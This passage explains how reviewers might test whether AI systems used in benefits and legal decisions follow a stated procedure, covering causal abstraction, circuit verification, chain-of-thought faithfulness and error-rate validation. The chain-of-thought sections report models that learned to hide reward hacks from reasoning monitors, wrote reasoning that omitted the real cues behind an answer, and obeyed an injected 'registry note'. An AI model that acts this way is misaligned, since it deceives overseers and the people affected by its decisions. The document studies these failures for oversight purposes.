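gap = (2P − Q) / 3  and  savings = (2Q − P) / 3.

The reviewer converts both claims, replaces A's gap of 2 with B's gap of 9, and converts back to P = 21 and Q = 15. The sum is 36, and the network flags the claim, as the procedure predicts.

Nobody could find a map between an algorithm's variables and a network's internal values by hand in a layer with thousands of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, in which a computer adjusts the map step by step, keeping the network's weights fixed, until swapping internal values between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this kind of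 test to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

The choice of map can decide the question the agency cares about. In the sound network described earlier, which received the gap as an input, one unit computes gap + savings, plus 3 if the claimant is foreign. The second unit is 3 for a foreign claimant and 0 for a national, and the network subtracts it from the first. Suppose the reviewer assumes that the first unit holds the total, and copies its value from a foreigner with a total of 9 into claim A, which comes from a national. The copied value is 12, and the second unit is 0 for claim A, so the network flags a claim that the procedure would leave alone. If the map instead defines the total as the first unit minus the second, the copied value is 9 and the network passes.

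A network that passes may still use nationality in its intermediate steps, because causal abstraction allows parts that correspond to nothing in the procedure, such as the 3 in the second unit.

The same map reveals the fault in the network whose total is 1 too high for foreigners. Copying the total from a foreigner whose correct total is 9.5 puts 10.5 into claim A and triggers a flag that the procedure doesn't predict. This check would miss the fault if the test cases included no such foreigners, as would ordinary testing.

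### When the map does the work

The map for P and Q only adds, subtracts and rescales. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires maps to be so simple, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens without that limit. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task if five conditions hold:

- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can;
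- every layer retains enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- at every layer, some set of values would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

They consider these conditions reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge exceptions, especially to the third.

Each claim leaves a different set of values in a layer, so the map in the proof can identify the claim from those values and look up its income gap, even if the network never computed the gap. After a swap, the map can insert whatever values will make the remaining layers give the predicted answer. The reviewer would see a perfect score even though the map had carried out the procedure for the network.

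Sutter and colleagues then tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm identifies which of the two people is giving and outputs the other's name. The models with 160 and 410 million weights had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. Flexible maps nevertheless reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent on models of every size tested before any training, when their weights were still random. Random models do not give the right answers, so they fail the fifth condition, which means the problem also occurs in practice in cases the theorem does not cover.

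The maps with perfect scores worked on new sentences, but a map fitted with one set of names had low accuracy when tested with another. It had apparently memorised patterns tied to the names. A reviewer can therefore ask for tests with incomes and savings that nobody used to fit the map. This check is useful but gives no guarantee, because the theorem does not rule out a codebook that also covers the new values.

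Some matches also failed in practice. In a smaller experiment, a network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One candidate algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that even the flexible maps were too small to find the match that the theorem guarantees.

### Restricting the map

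A linear map can take only weighted sums of a layer's values, so it is far less able to do the network's computation itself. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own skill, as they should in a test of the model. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned a little of it too. Sutter and colleagues admit that their preference for linear maps rests on an intuition they cannot formalize.

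The restriction assumes that a weighted sum can recover each quantity the network stores, which is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. If the agency's network stored the gap differently, it could follow the procedure and still fail the comparison. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store them non-linearly. Whether a network counts as an exception depends partly on how "linear" is defined. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension.

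Linear maps can also produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a map links a fact that the network stores but does not use for a decision to another value that controls the decision.

Suppose the agency's network computes a score equal to the correct total and flags scores above 10. It also has a unit that records nationality, 1 for a foreigner and 0 for a national, but no later step reads that unit. A reviewer suspects that the real rule is "flag foreigners" and fits a map with two coordinates:

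N = nationality  and  R = score − 20 × nationality.

The reviewer copies N from a foreigner's claim into claim A. R stays at 5 and N becomes 1, so converting back gives a score of 5 + 20 = 25, and the network flags the claim. Copying N from a national's claim changes nothing. When the base claim comes from a national and has a total of 10 or less, every swap gives the result that "flag foreigners" predicts, even though the network never uses nationality. The agency would be wrongly accused of discrimination because of the reviewer's map.

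Sutter and colleagues produced the same effect in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. With a linear map, they made the model appear to follow a deliberately absurd rule of grammar, under which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. Since nobody would seriously propose that rule, they also examined a plausible one. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 from the units column to the tens. If a language model does this too, replacing its internal value for the carry with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

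In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, maps that only rotate a layer's values could not find such a carry, but slightly more flexible linear maps could. When the researchers removed the part of the layer that the more flexible map had identified, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it could add almost as well without the supposed carry. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1 percent.

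This removal test takes little effort, and a reviewer should run it after every successful swap test. Deleting the unused unit in the nationality example would change no flag and so expose the false accusation. Such a result is strong evidence that a unit is unused, but not proof, because language models can compensate for the loss of a part they normally use. Restricting maps to rotations further reduces the risk of false matches, but Sutter and colleagues prove that such matches remain possible under stricter conditions.

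### More than one procedure can fit

Even when a network's internal steps match the intended procedure, they may also match other procedures. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic problems so that they could try a very large number of explanations. One network, with two layers of three units, had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

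When the researchers widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

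The agency's sound network has the same ambiguity. It can be described as adding the income gap and savings, or as adding a surcharge of 3 for foreigners and then removing it. Each description passes every swap test under its own map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each quantity.

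Whether the difference between the two descriptions matters depends on the dispute. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Either description is adequate for a claimant who objects to the flag, since both give the same flags. But if the law forbids the agency to process nationality at all, the network is lawful under only one of them.

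### Starting from the network instead

The methods so far start with a procedure and search the network for it, whereas *circuit discovery* starts with the network. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts that reproduces its behaviour on some task. A typical program goes through the parts one by one, replaces each with a fixed value such as zero or its average, and leaves it out if the output barely changes. A person then tries to work out what the remaining parts compute. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that this last step usually takes considerable manual effort.

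The result depends on the order in which a program removes connections and on whether it removes them singly or in groups. In the agency's sound network, nationality feeds into both units. Cutting only one connection changes some foreigners' flags, so a program that tries single cuts will keep both and report that the network depends on nationality. Cutting both together changes no flag. Hadad and colleagues distinguish circuits with no removable single part from circuits with no removable group of parts. A reviewer asking about nationality needs the second kind.

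Most programs that find circuits check only on sample inputs that the circuit agrees with the full network. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to guarantee agreement over whole ranges of inputs. They give the circuit and the full network the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. If the proof still succeeds when a part is removed from the circuit, the program leaves that part out permanently.

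The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. Each range consisted of small changes to the pixels of three sample images. The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find. The fourth column gives the share of them that stayed within the tolerance across the range. That share was always 100 percent for the circuits found by proof.

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held | Time per verified circuit |
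|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 units | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Sorting small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

A filter is a group of units that detects one pattern across an image. The verified circuits were only slightly larger than those found by the usual sampling methods, so these methods seem to miss a few very important parts.

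Setting the removed parts to zero is arbitrary, since they may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues can also prove a second guarantee, that a circuit still agrees with the network whatever values the removed parts take for inputs in the range. Between 33 and 63 percent of circuits found by setting the removed parts to zeros or averages met this standard. Proving it for the photograph network took about 90 minutes per circuit. When a circuit has both guarantees and some further conditions hold, their program provably ends with a circuit from which nobody can remove any group of parts.

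For the benefits agency, a verified circuit with no connection from nationality would prove that, throughout the stated range, the network's scores stay within the tolerance of a calculation that ignores nationality. This result is stronger and more specific than an interchange score. Someone would still have to show that the remaining parts compute a gap, add savings and compare the total with 10.

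### Large models in late 2026

The largest network in those tests had 72 filters, and verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. For large models, researchers rely on sampled tests and on tools that break a layer's values down into simpler *features*, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text mentions a certain subject. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, dates its use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. Its known faults include duplicate features and features that change when someone retrains it from a different random start, so an opposing expert could repeat the analysis in good faith and get a different list of features.

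The survey describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. They also report that some in the field are calling for reproducible and falsifiable claims, much as a court applying *Daubert* would. Sun and Toneva say the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, so an expert can't yet point to an agreed standard.

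Their own work avoids the problem by testing only whether two models use the same method, whatever that method is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect the task, then check whether the internal values of variants of different models are about as similar as those of variants of the same model. When the models completed sentences about who gave something to whom, similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of language models tested, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The largest model tested had nearly 3 billion weights.

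An agency that retrains its model might use such a test to see whether the new version works like the old one. If the old version added 1 to every foreigner's total, a high score would suggest that the new version does too.

### What a reviewer could testify to

Suppose the reviewer has the archived network and runs 2,000 swaps. An honest statement to a court might read: "I replaced the income gap in 2,000 claims, using a linear map fixed in advance. In 1,980 of them, the network then gave the flag that the written procedure predicts. Removing the part I identified as the gap made most of the network's flags wrong." The reviewer should add what the 20 failures had in common. If all 20 involved foreign claimants near the limit, the failures matter more than the 99 percent score.

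The reviewer could also make swaps in the contested claim, which has a gap of 7 and savings of 5. Replacing its gap with claim A's gap of 2 should bring the total to 7 and remove the flag. Replacing its total with a foreigner's total of 9.5 should also remove the flag, but in the faulty network the flag would remain. Unlike general accuracy figures, these swaps concern the decision under review.

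If the test succeeds, the reviewer has evidence that one part of the network behaves like the income gap in the cases tried. This does not establish that the network followed the procedure, because another algorithm might fit equally well and the network might behave differently in untested cases. A failed test does not rule the procedure out either, since the network may represent the gap in a form that the permitted maps cannot recover.

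Three things have to be settled before anyone sees the results:

- The procedure, including its intermediate quantities and whether any step may use nationality.
- The permitted maps, including the layer and how many dimensions a map may use. Otherwise an expert for either side can keep searching until a map gives the desired answer.
- The test cases. They should include swaps that ought to change the flag, foreign claimants close to the limit, and values that nobody used to fit the map.

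The agency could publish a commitment to all three along with its commitment to the network. It could also train the network to match the intended procedure from the start. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a training method that performs swaps and adjusts the weights until the network responds as a stated causal model predicts. The agency would then know which units should hold the income gap, and a reviewer years later could test those units without fitting a map. The reviewer would still need fresh cases, because training would have used the old ones.

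This comparison requires an intended procedure. The intelligence agency's cargo classifier learned from past shipments, and nobody wrote down the steps it should take. A reviewer could still test one suspicion at a time, such as whether the classifier flags a ship because of its port of departure, by swapping the network's internal representation of the port between two shipments. A positive result would give the analyst something to look into next, but the agency would still have to decide whether the port was a proper reason to flag a ship.

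## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

A language model can write an account of its steps before or alongside its answer, without anyone searching its internals. This written reasoning is called its *chain of thought*. Developers first got this text by asking for it in the prompt, and since 2024 they have also trained *reasoning models*, which write at length before they answer. Suppose the benefits agency gives a language model its written procedure and the contested claim, and the model writes: "Recorded income is 21 and declared income is 14, so the income gap is 7. Undeclared savings of 5 bring the total to 12. Paragraph 4 requires a flag above 10."

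A model's written reasoning can read like a short judgment, with facts, a rule and a result, or like the clear and logical argument that Directive 203 requires of intelligence analysts. Judges give reasons partly so that the losing side can find a mistake and appeal. Some judges no doubt reach a result first and find the reasons later, but a higher court can still overturn the decision if the reasons are unsound. No similar process makes a language model's answer depend on its written reasons, so a reviewer has to ask whether those reasons affected the answer.

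### Valid, properly sourced and relied on

The agency's text is *valid* if the flag follows from the steps, which anyone can check by hand. Its source is real if the procedure has a paragraph 4 that sets this limit, which is easy to look up. The flag *depended* on paragraph 4 if a different paragraph 4 would have led the model to a different decision. The text is not enough to establish this, because the model could have based the flag on the claimant's nationality and then written the same calculation.

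*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) points out that a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real law, or cite a real authority that made no difference to the verdict. Lawyers can look up citations in databases, and some programs can check whether a legal argument follows from its premises, but neither method detects a real citation that played no part in the verdict.

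Detecting that requires an experiment. The reviewer could change the limit in paragraph 4 from 10 to 15 and submit the claim again. A model that relies on the paragraph should now write that 12 is below the limit, and should not flag the claim.

The way language models work allows either result. When the model reaches the verdict, it can use the "12" it has just written, so the text can influence the decision, unlike a letter written afterwards. But the original claim, including the claimant's nationality, is still in the input, and the model can use that directly.

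### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on legal questions. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion weights each. They told each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict. Then they kept the facts of each case the same and changed the authority.

One task used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In an illustrative case, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model decides in one run whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life, and in another whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. In the second task, the model decided whether a US Supreme Court opinion belonged to a given area of law, and in the third, whether a confidentiality agreement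 contained a given obligation.

The fourth task, CaseHOLD, shows an excerpt from an American judgment that cites an earlier case, hides the earlier case's holding (the point of law it decided), and offers five possible holdings. The researchers kept the question and replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe".

Models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of outputs. The table shows how often their verdicts changed, from the least to the most responsive model. The last column covers only cases in which the two questions have different correct answers. For the confidentiality agreements, these are 12 of the 30 documents in the main sample. For the human-rights and Supreme Court tasks, the researchers drew a new sample.

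| Task | What changed | Verdict changed, main sample | Verdict changed, where it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Supreme Court | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | Real case name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% | not applicable |

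Sadhu and colleagues conclude that when a model names an authority, this is weak evidence that its verdict depends on that authority. The gap remained even in the model with 70 billion weights, which changed its verdict in 76.7 percent of the Supreme Court cases but only 40 percent of the human-rights cases. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall, although the researchers had to rebuild it from partial files.

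They also added a fake "registry note" to the facts of the human-rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3 to 96.4 percent of cases. Many of these verdicts would have been the same without the note, since half the cases were real violations. Each model's verdicts with and without the note differed in 18.5 to 41.4 percent of cases. A reviewer should therefore read the documents the model received, as well as its reasoning, in case a document contains an instruction.

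### What an unchanged verdict can mean

These results rest on about 30 cases per model and task, so a single case moves a percentage by more than three points. The 58.6 percent figure for the most responsive model on the human-rights task has a 95 percent confidence interval of 41.4 to 75.9. The zero on CaseHOLD comes from one model with 18 usable cases. A model whose true rate of changing its answer was 15 percent would show no changes in 18 cases about one time in 20. The evidence for ranking the models is weaker still, because only one of 30 pairwise comparisons remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

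CaseHOLD is also the least informative task about dependence. If the excerpt describes what the earlier case was about, a good lawyer could pick the right holding without knowing the case's name, and should give the same answer after the name was swapped. Sadhu and colleagues accept this and say the task measures only sensitivity to the name. To find out whether a model relied on the precedent, someone would have to change what the precedent decided.

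In the other tasks, the same verdict can be correct under two different authorities. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, for example, "no violation" is correct under both. The cases in the last column avoid this problem because a model that answered both questions correctly would change its verdict every time. Compared with that standard, change rates of 21.4 to 66.7 percent look poor.

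Ordinary mistakes also lower the figure. Suppose a model relies on the article in every case but misjudges one question in five. Its two verdicts will differ when it gets both questions right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they will differ in 68 percent of cases. On the confidentiality agreements, most models were right about three-quarters of the time in the main sample. By the same arithmetic, they should change their verdicts in about 60 to 65 percent of cases even if they always relied on the clause. Most changed their verdicts in 64 to 67 percent of cases.

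In the human-rights cases, by contrast, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict only 48.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy of 88.9 percent on the main sample implies that it would change about 80 percent of its verdicts. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figure comes from other cases and a model's two mistakes may be linked, but carelessness alone does not easily explain so large a gap.

A changed verdict can also mislead. Rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of the human-rights verdicts, so some changes after a swap are probably noise. Replacing Article 8 with an invented article changed 10 to 51.7 percent of them, and for two models this had more effect than the real swap. Many of those changes may have been correct, though, because a model should find no violation of an article that does not exist.

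The researchers also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict by decoding its internal values at the end of each sentence. In the human-rights task, they found no model that settled before it had named the article. But the test could hardly have detected an earlier decision, because the models usually named the article in their first sentence, as the prompt encouraged, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence.

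The figures therefore do not establish how often these models ignore the law. But they show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict depended on the cited law, because the models gave a correct citation almost every time, including when the verdict did not follow that law.

### From planted hints to production models

Researchers have suspected since at least 2023 that a model's written reasoning may not show how it decided. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue favouring one answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "A"; in another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers while almost never mentioning the cue.

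In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. In the benefits case, a reviewer could change "bring the total to 12" to "bring the total to 8". If the model still flags the claim, either the total did not matter or the model corrected the error without saying so. The researchers found that the influence of the text varied greatly from task to task, and that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested.

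Reasoning models reduced this problem but did not solve it. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave such models hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models without hints by asking whether one thing was larger than another, then reversing the question. It looked for models that systematically gave both questions the same answer and argued for each. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. This method detects only contradictions, so a model that consistently follows an undisclosed reason would pass.

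### How a model described its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's description of its method with its internal steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one. This is probably because the model learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right, but learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written.

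The researchers traced the steps through a more readable approximation of the network, so their account of its internals is not exact. The model also wrote its explanation after the answer. If it had worked through the columns in writing first, those digits could have contributed to the total. Reviewers should treat an explanation requested a year later as weaker evidence than reasoning the model wrote before answering.

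### When training changes what a model discloses

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models often learn shortcuts called *reward hacks*, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

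Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The reasoning left out 11.2 percent of the hacks at the start and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring software was not given the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

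One small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but OpenAI had found the same pattern earlier. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, its researchers had one model read another's reasoning and report reward hacks, which worked far better than checking only actions and outputs. When they added the monitoring model's verdict to the training score, behaviour improved at first, but with heavier training, models learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

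The benefits agency could make this mistake with good intentions. If it penalised its model for mentioning nationality in its reasoning, the mentions would probably disappear, but nationality might still affect the flags. A reviewer should ask the developer whether anything in training scored the reasoning text.

### Scoring faithfulness automatically

A reviewer with thousands of decisions to examine might prefer a program that scores each text for faithfulness. One common measure removes the steps one at a time and records how much the probability of the original answer changes. For a text with *T* steps and answer *a*,

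score = (1/*T*) Σ |P(*a* | all steps) − P(*a* | all steps except *i*)|.

Suppose the probability of a flag is 0.98 with all three of the benefits model's sentences in place, and 0.97, 0.68 and 0.95 when each is removed in turn. The changes are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.03, which average to a score of about 0.11. A higher score is supposed to mean that the text is more faithful, because the answer depends more on the steps.

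Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared such measures with human judgments of 1,304 texts that four models wrote in response to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates a random unfaithful text as more suspect than a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The step-removal measure scored 0.349 on the 633 texts with full data, which means it tended to rate faithful texts as more suspect than unfaithful ones.

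The average scores suggest why. Among texts with correct answers, the faithful ones averaged 0.230 and the after-the-fact justifications 0.405. A model that can solve the problem can fill in a missing step, so removing one changes little. An argument built around a predetermined answer is more likely to fail when a step is removed. The measure seems to reflect how tightly the text and the answer fit together, which is different from faithfulness.

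Wrong answers accounted for 69 percent of the unfaithful texts, and none of the algorithmic measures did detectably better than chance at telling whether the text behind a wrong answer was faithful. Prompting another language model to judge the text worked best, scoring 0.782 overall, but it scored 0.830 on correct answers and only 0.679 on wrong ones. People are more likely to contest wrong decisions, so a reviewer would often be relying on this method where it performs worst.

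The people who labelled the texts could probably see whether each answer was correct, which may have inflated the 69 percent. To avoid relying on their labels, Angdembay and colleagues built a separate test using hints. In one example, a model answered a mathematics problem with E. When the user suggested B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the suggestion. The step-removal measure also gave results in the wrong direction on these texts, with scores of 0.389 and 0.251 for the two models tested. Access to the weights helped somewhat. A simple classifier trained on one model's internal values scored 0.67 on that model's wrong answers, and combining it with the language-model judge improved on the judge alone.

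### When the written steps do the work

Most of these experiments used questions a model could answer without writing anything first. Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that harder tasks are different. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to write something. On a long problem, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes such text as part of the computation. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the text can also contain things the model would learn to keep out of its answer, such as an intention to cheat.

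Suppose the agency's model has to match 400 bank transactions against a claimant's declared income. If it can do this only by keeping a running total in its written reasoning, it probably used that total to reach its answer. A reviewer could check whether the model needs the written steps by running it without them. If it becomes much less accurate, it needed them, although it might also have used other facts about the claimant.

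OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* accepts that a model's written reasoning is not its full computation, but argues that most practical purposes do not require complete faithfulness. It focuses on *monitorability*, meaning how well someone reading the text can predict particular things about the model's behaviour. One example, from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, is whether the model relied on a particular hint. Asking the model follow-up questions made such predictions more accurate. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but used more computation.

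This is a good defence of monitoring, but it is less useful to a court. A monitor that catches most reward hacks is valuable to a developer watching a million runs, but a claimant is contesting a single decision, which may be one the monitor missed.

The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks than it used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Adding an income gap to savings takes a person far less than 15 minutes, and much of what a benefits caseworker or a cargo analyst does with a single file may also be short enough for the model to do without written reasoning.

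OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It reports that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes there. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that gains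 in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because legal accountability depends on it.

### What a reviewer can do with the text

A reviewer can check the written reasoning as they would an argument from anyone. If the figures are in the record, the sum is right, and paragraph 4 contains the limit, then the flag agrees with the procedure, however the model produced it. An analyst can likewise check each source in a model's argument about a shipment and adopt only the claims they support.

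The text can also be evidence against the agency. If it reads "the claimant is foreign, so a stricter view is appropriate", the reviewer has a specific reason to suspect that nationality affected the flag, and can test whether it did. A text that doesn't mention nationality is much weaker evidence in the agency's favour, because models often leave out what influenced them and training can make them leave out more.

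For either purpose, the reviewer needs the original reasoning, the full prompt and every document the model received. The text on file may be only a summary of the reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the reasoning itself.

The text alone does not establish that the model followed the procedure, or that an explanation gives the principles "actually applied", as the GDPR requires. A reviewer who can still run the archived model can test whether it relied on paragraph 4. They could take 200 claims with totals above 10 and no higher than 15, including the contested one, and raise the limit in paragraph 4 to 15. If the model relied on that paragraph, every flag should disappear. They should also reword the paragraph without changing its meaning, to see how many flags disappear by chance, and run each version several times because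 the software may pick tokens at random. If raising the limit removes 196 flags and rewording removes 2, the flags clearly depend on the limit. They may also depend on nationality, so the reviewer should take claims with totals close to 10 and change only the nationality.

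## Validation by measured error rates

To validate a model, testers run it on cases whose answers they know and count the mistakes. This directly measures how often the model is right, whereas changing paragraph 4 and resubmitting 200 claims shows only what its answers depend on.

### A rate instead of a reason

Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first, then learn to trust the device. Both groups base their trust on the device's past performance. Shen would judge an AI system in the same way, against a "contract" that names the task and the kind of data. If there are plenty of such cases, testers can measure whether the model meets the contract. Otherwise they have to infer this from results on other tasks or data, which is weaker evidence.

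A court also has reason to prefer a measured error rate to an explanation, because the other side can repeat the measurement, while a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with how the model decided. The draft note to Rule 707 likewise lets a low error rate make up for a missing explanation.

The comparison with medical instruments is limited because an electrocardiogram machine's engineers can explain it even if the doctor can't. They know that a loose electrode distorts the trace, so they can tell hospitals what to avoid. With a learned model, often nobody knows which conditions cause errors like this until a test happens to include them. Shen accepts that understanding a model helps when people cannot state the contract precisely.

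### Designing the study

Suppose the benefits agency wants to validate its network. It first freezes the version to be tested, ideally by publishing a commitment to the weights. It then randomly samples claims of the kind the network will face, including claims it did not flag, because a study of flagged claims alone would not reveal the ones it missed. Caseworkers establish the right answer for each claim without seeing the network's output, because knowing that a computer flagged a claim may make them look harder for reasons to agree. Testers with no stake in the result run the network and count its errors using a method they fixed beforehand.

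Establishing the right answers is usually the hardest part of measuring an error rate. DWP treated its staff's decisions to refuse payment as correct, so its figures measure agreement with staff. Forensic laboratories can know the right answers by mixing DNA from known people, but these mixtures may be cleaner than a swab from a gun, and so less like real cases.

### How much a clean test proves

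If a model's true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred tests without an error therefore support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 percent. One error in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to about 2.1 percent. The agency's faulty network, which is wrong on 1 percent of claims, would still make no errors in 300 random tests about one time in 20.

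Supporting an error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent tests with no errors. If testers test 30 claims in ten slightly altered versions each, they have something closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the lowest error rate they can support is closer to 10 percent.

### Rare errors in a large database

Even a very low error rate can produce mostly wrong results when a model makes many comparisons. Suppose police compare a photograph with a database of 10 million faces, using software that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. They should expect 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100 false matches. If the software also finds the culprit, only about one match in 101 is correct. The software would have to make no more than one such error in a billion comparisons to average one false match per hundred searches.

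In a 2023 study, Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured how watchlist size affects false alerts from the software that London's Metropolitan Police use to scan crowds. At the setting tested, the software gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. It recognised 89 percent of the people on the list. If 60,000 people walk past the camera and five of them are on a list of 10,000, police should expect about ten false alerts and four or five correct ones.

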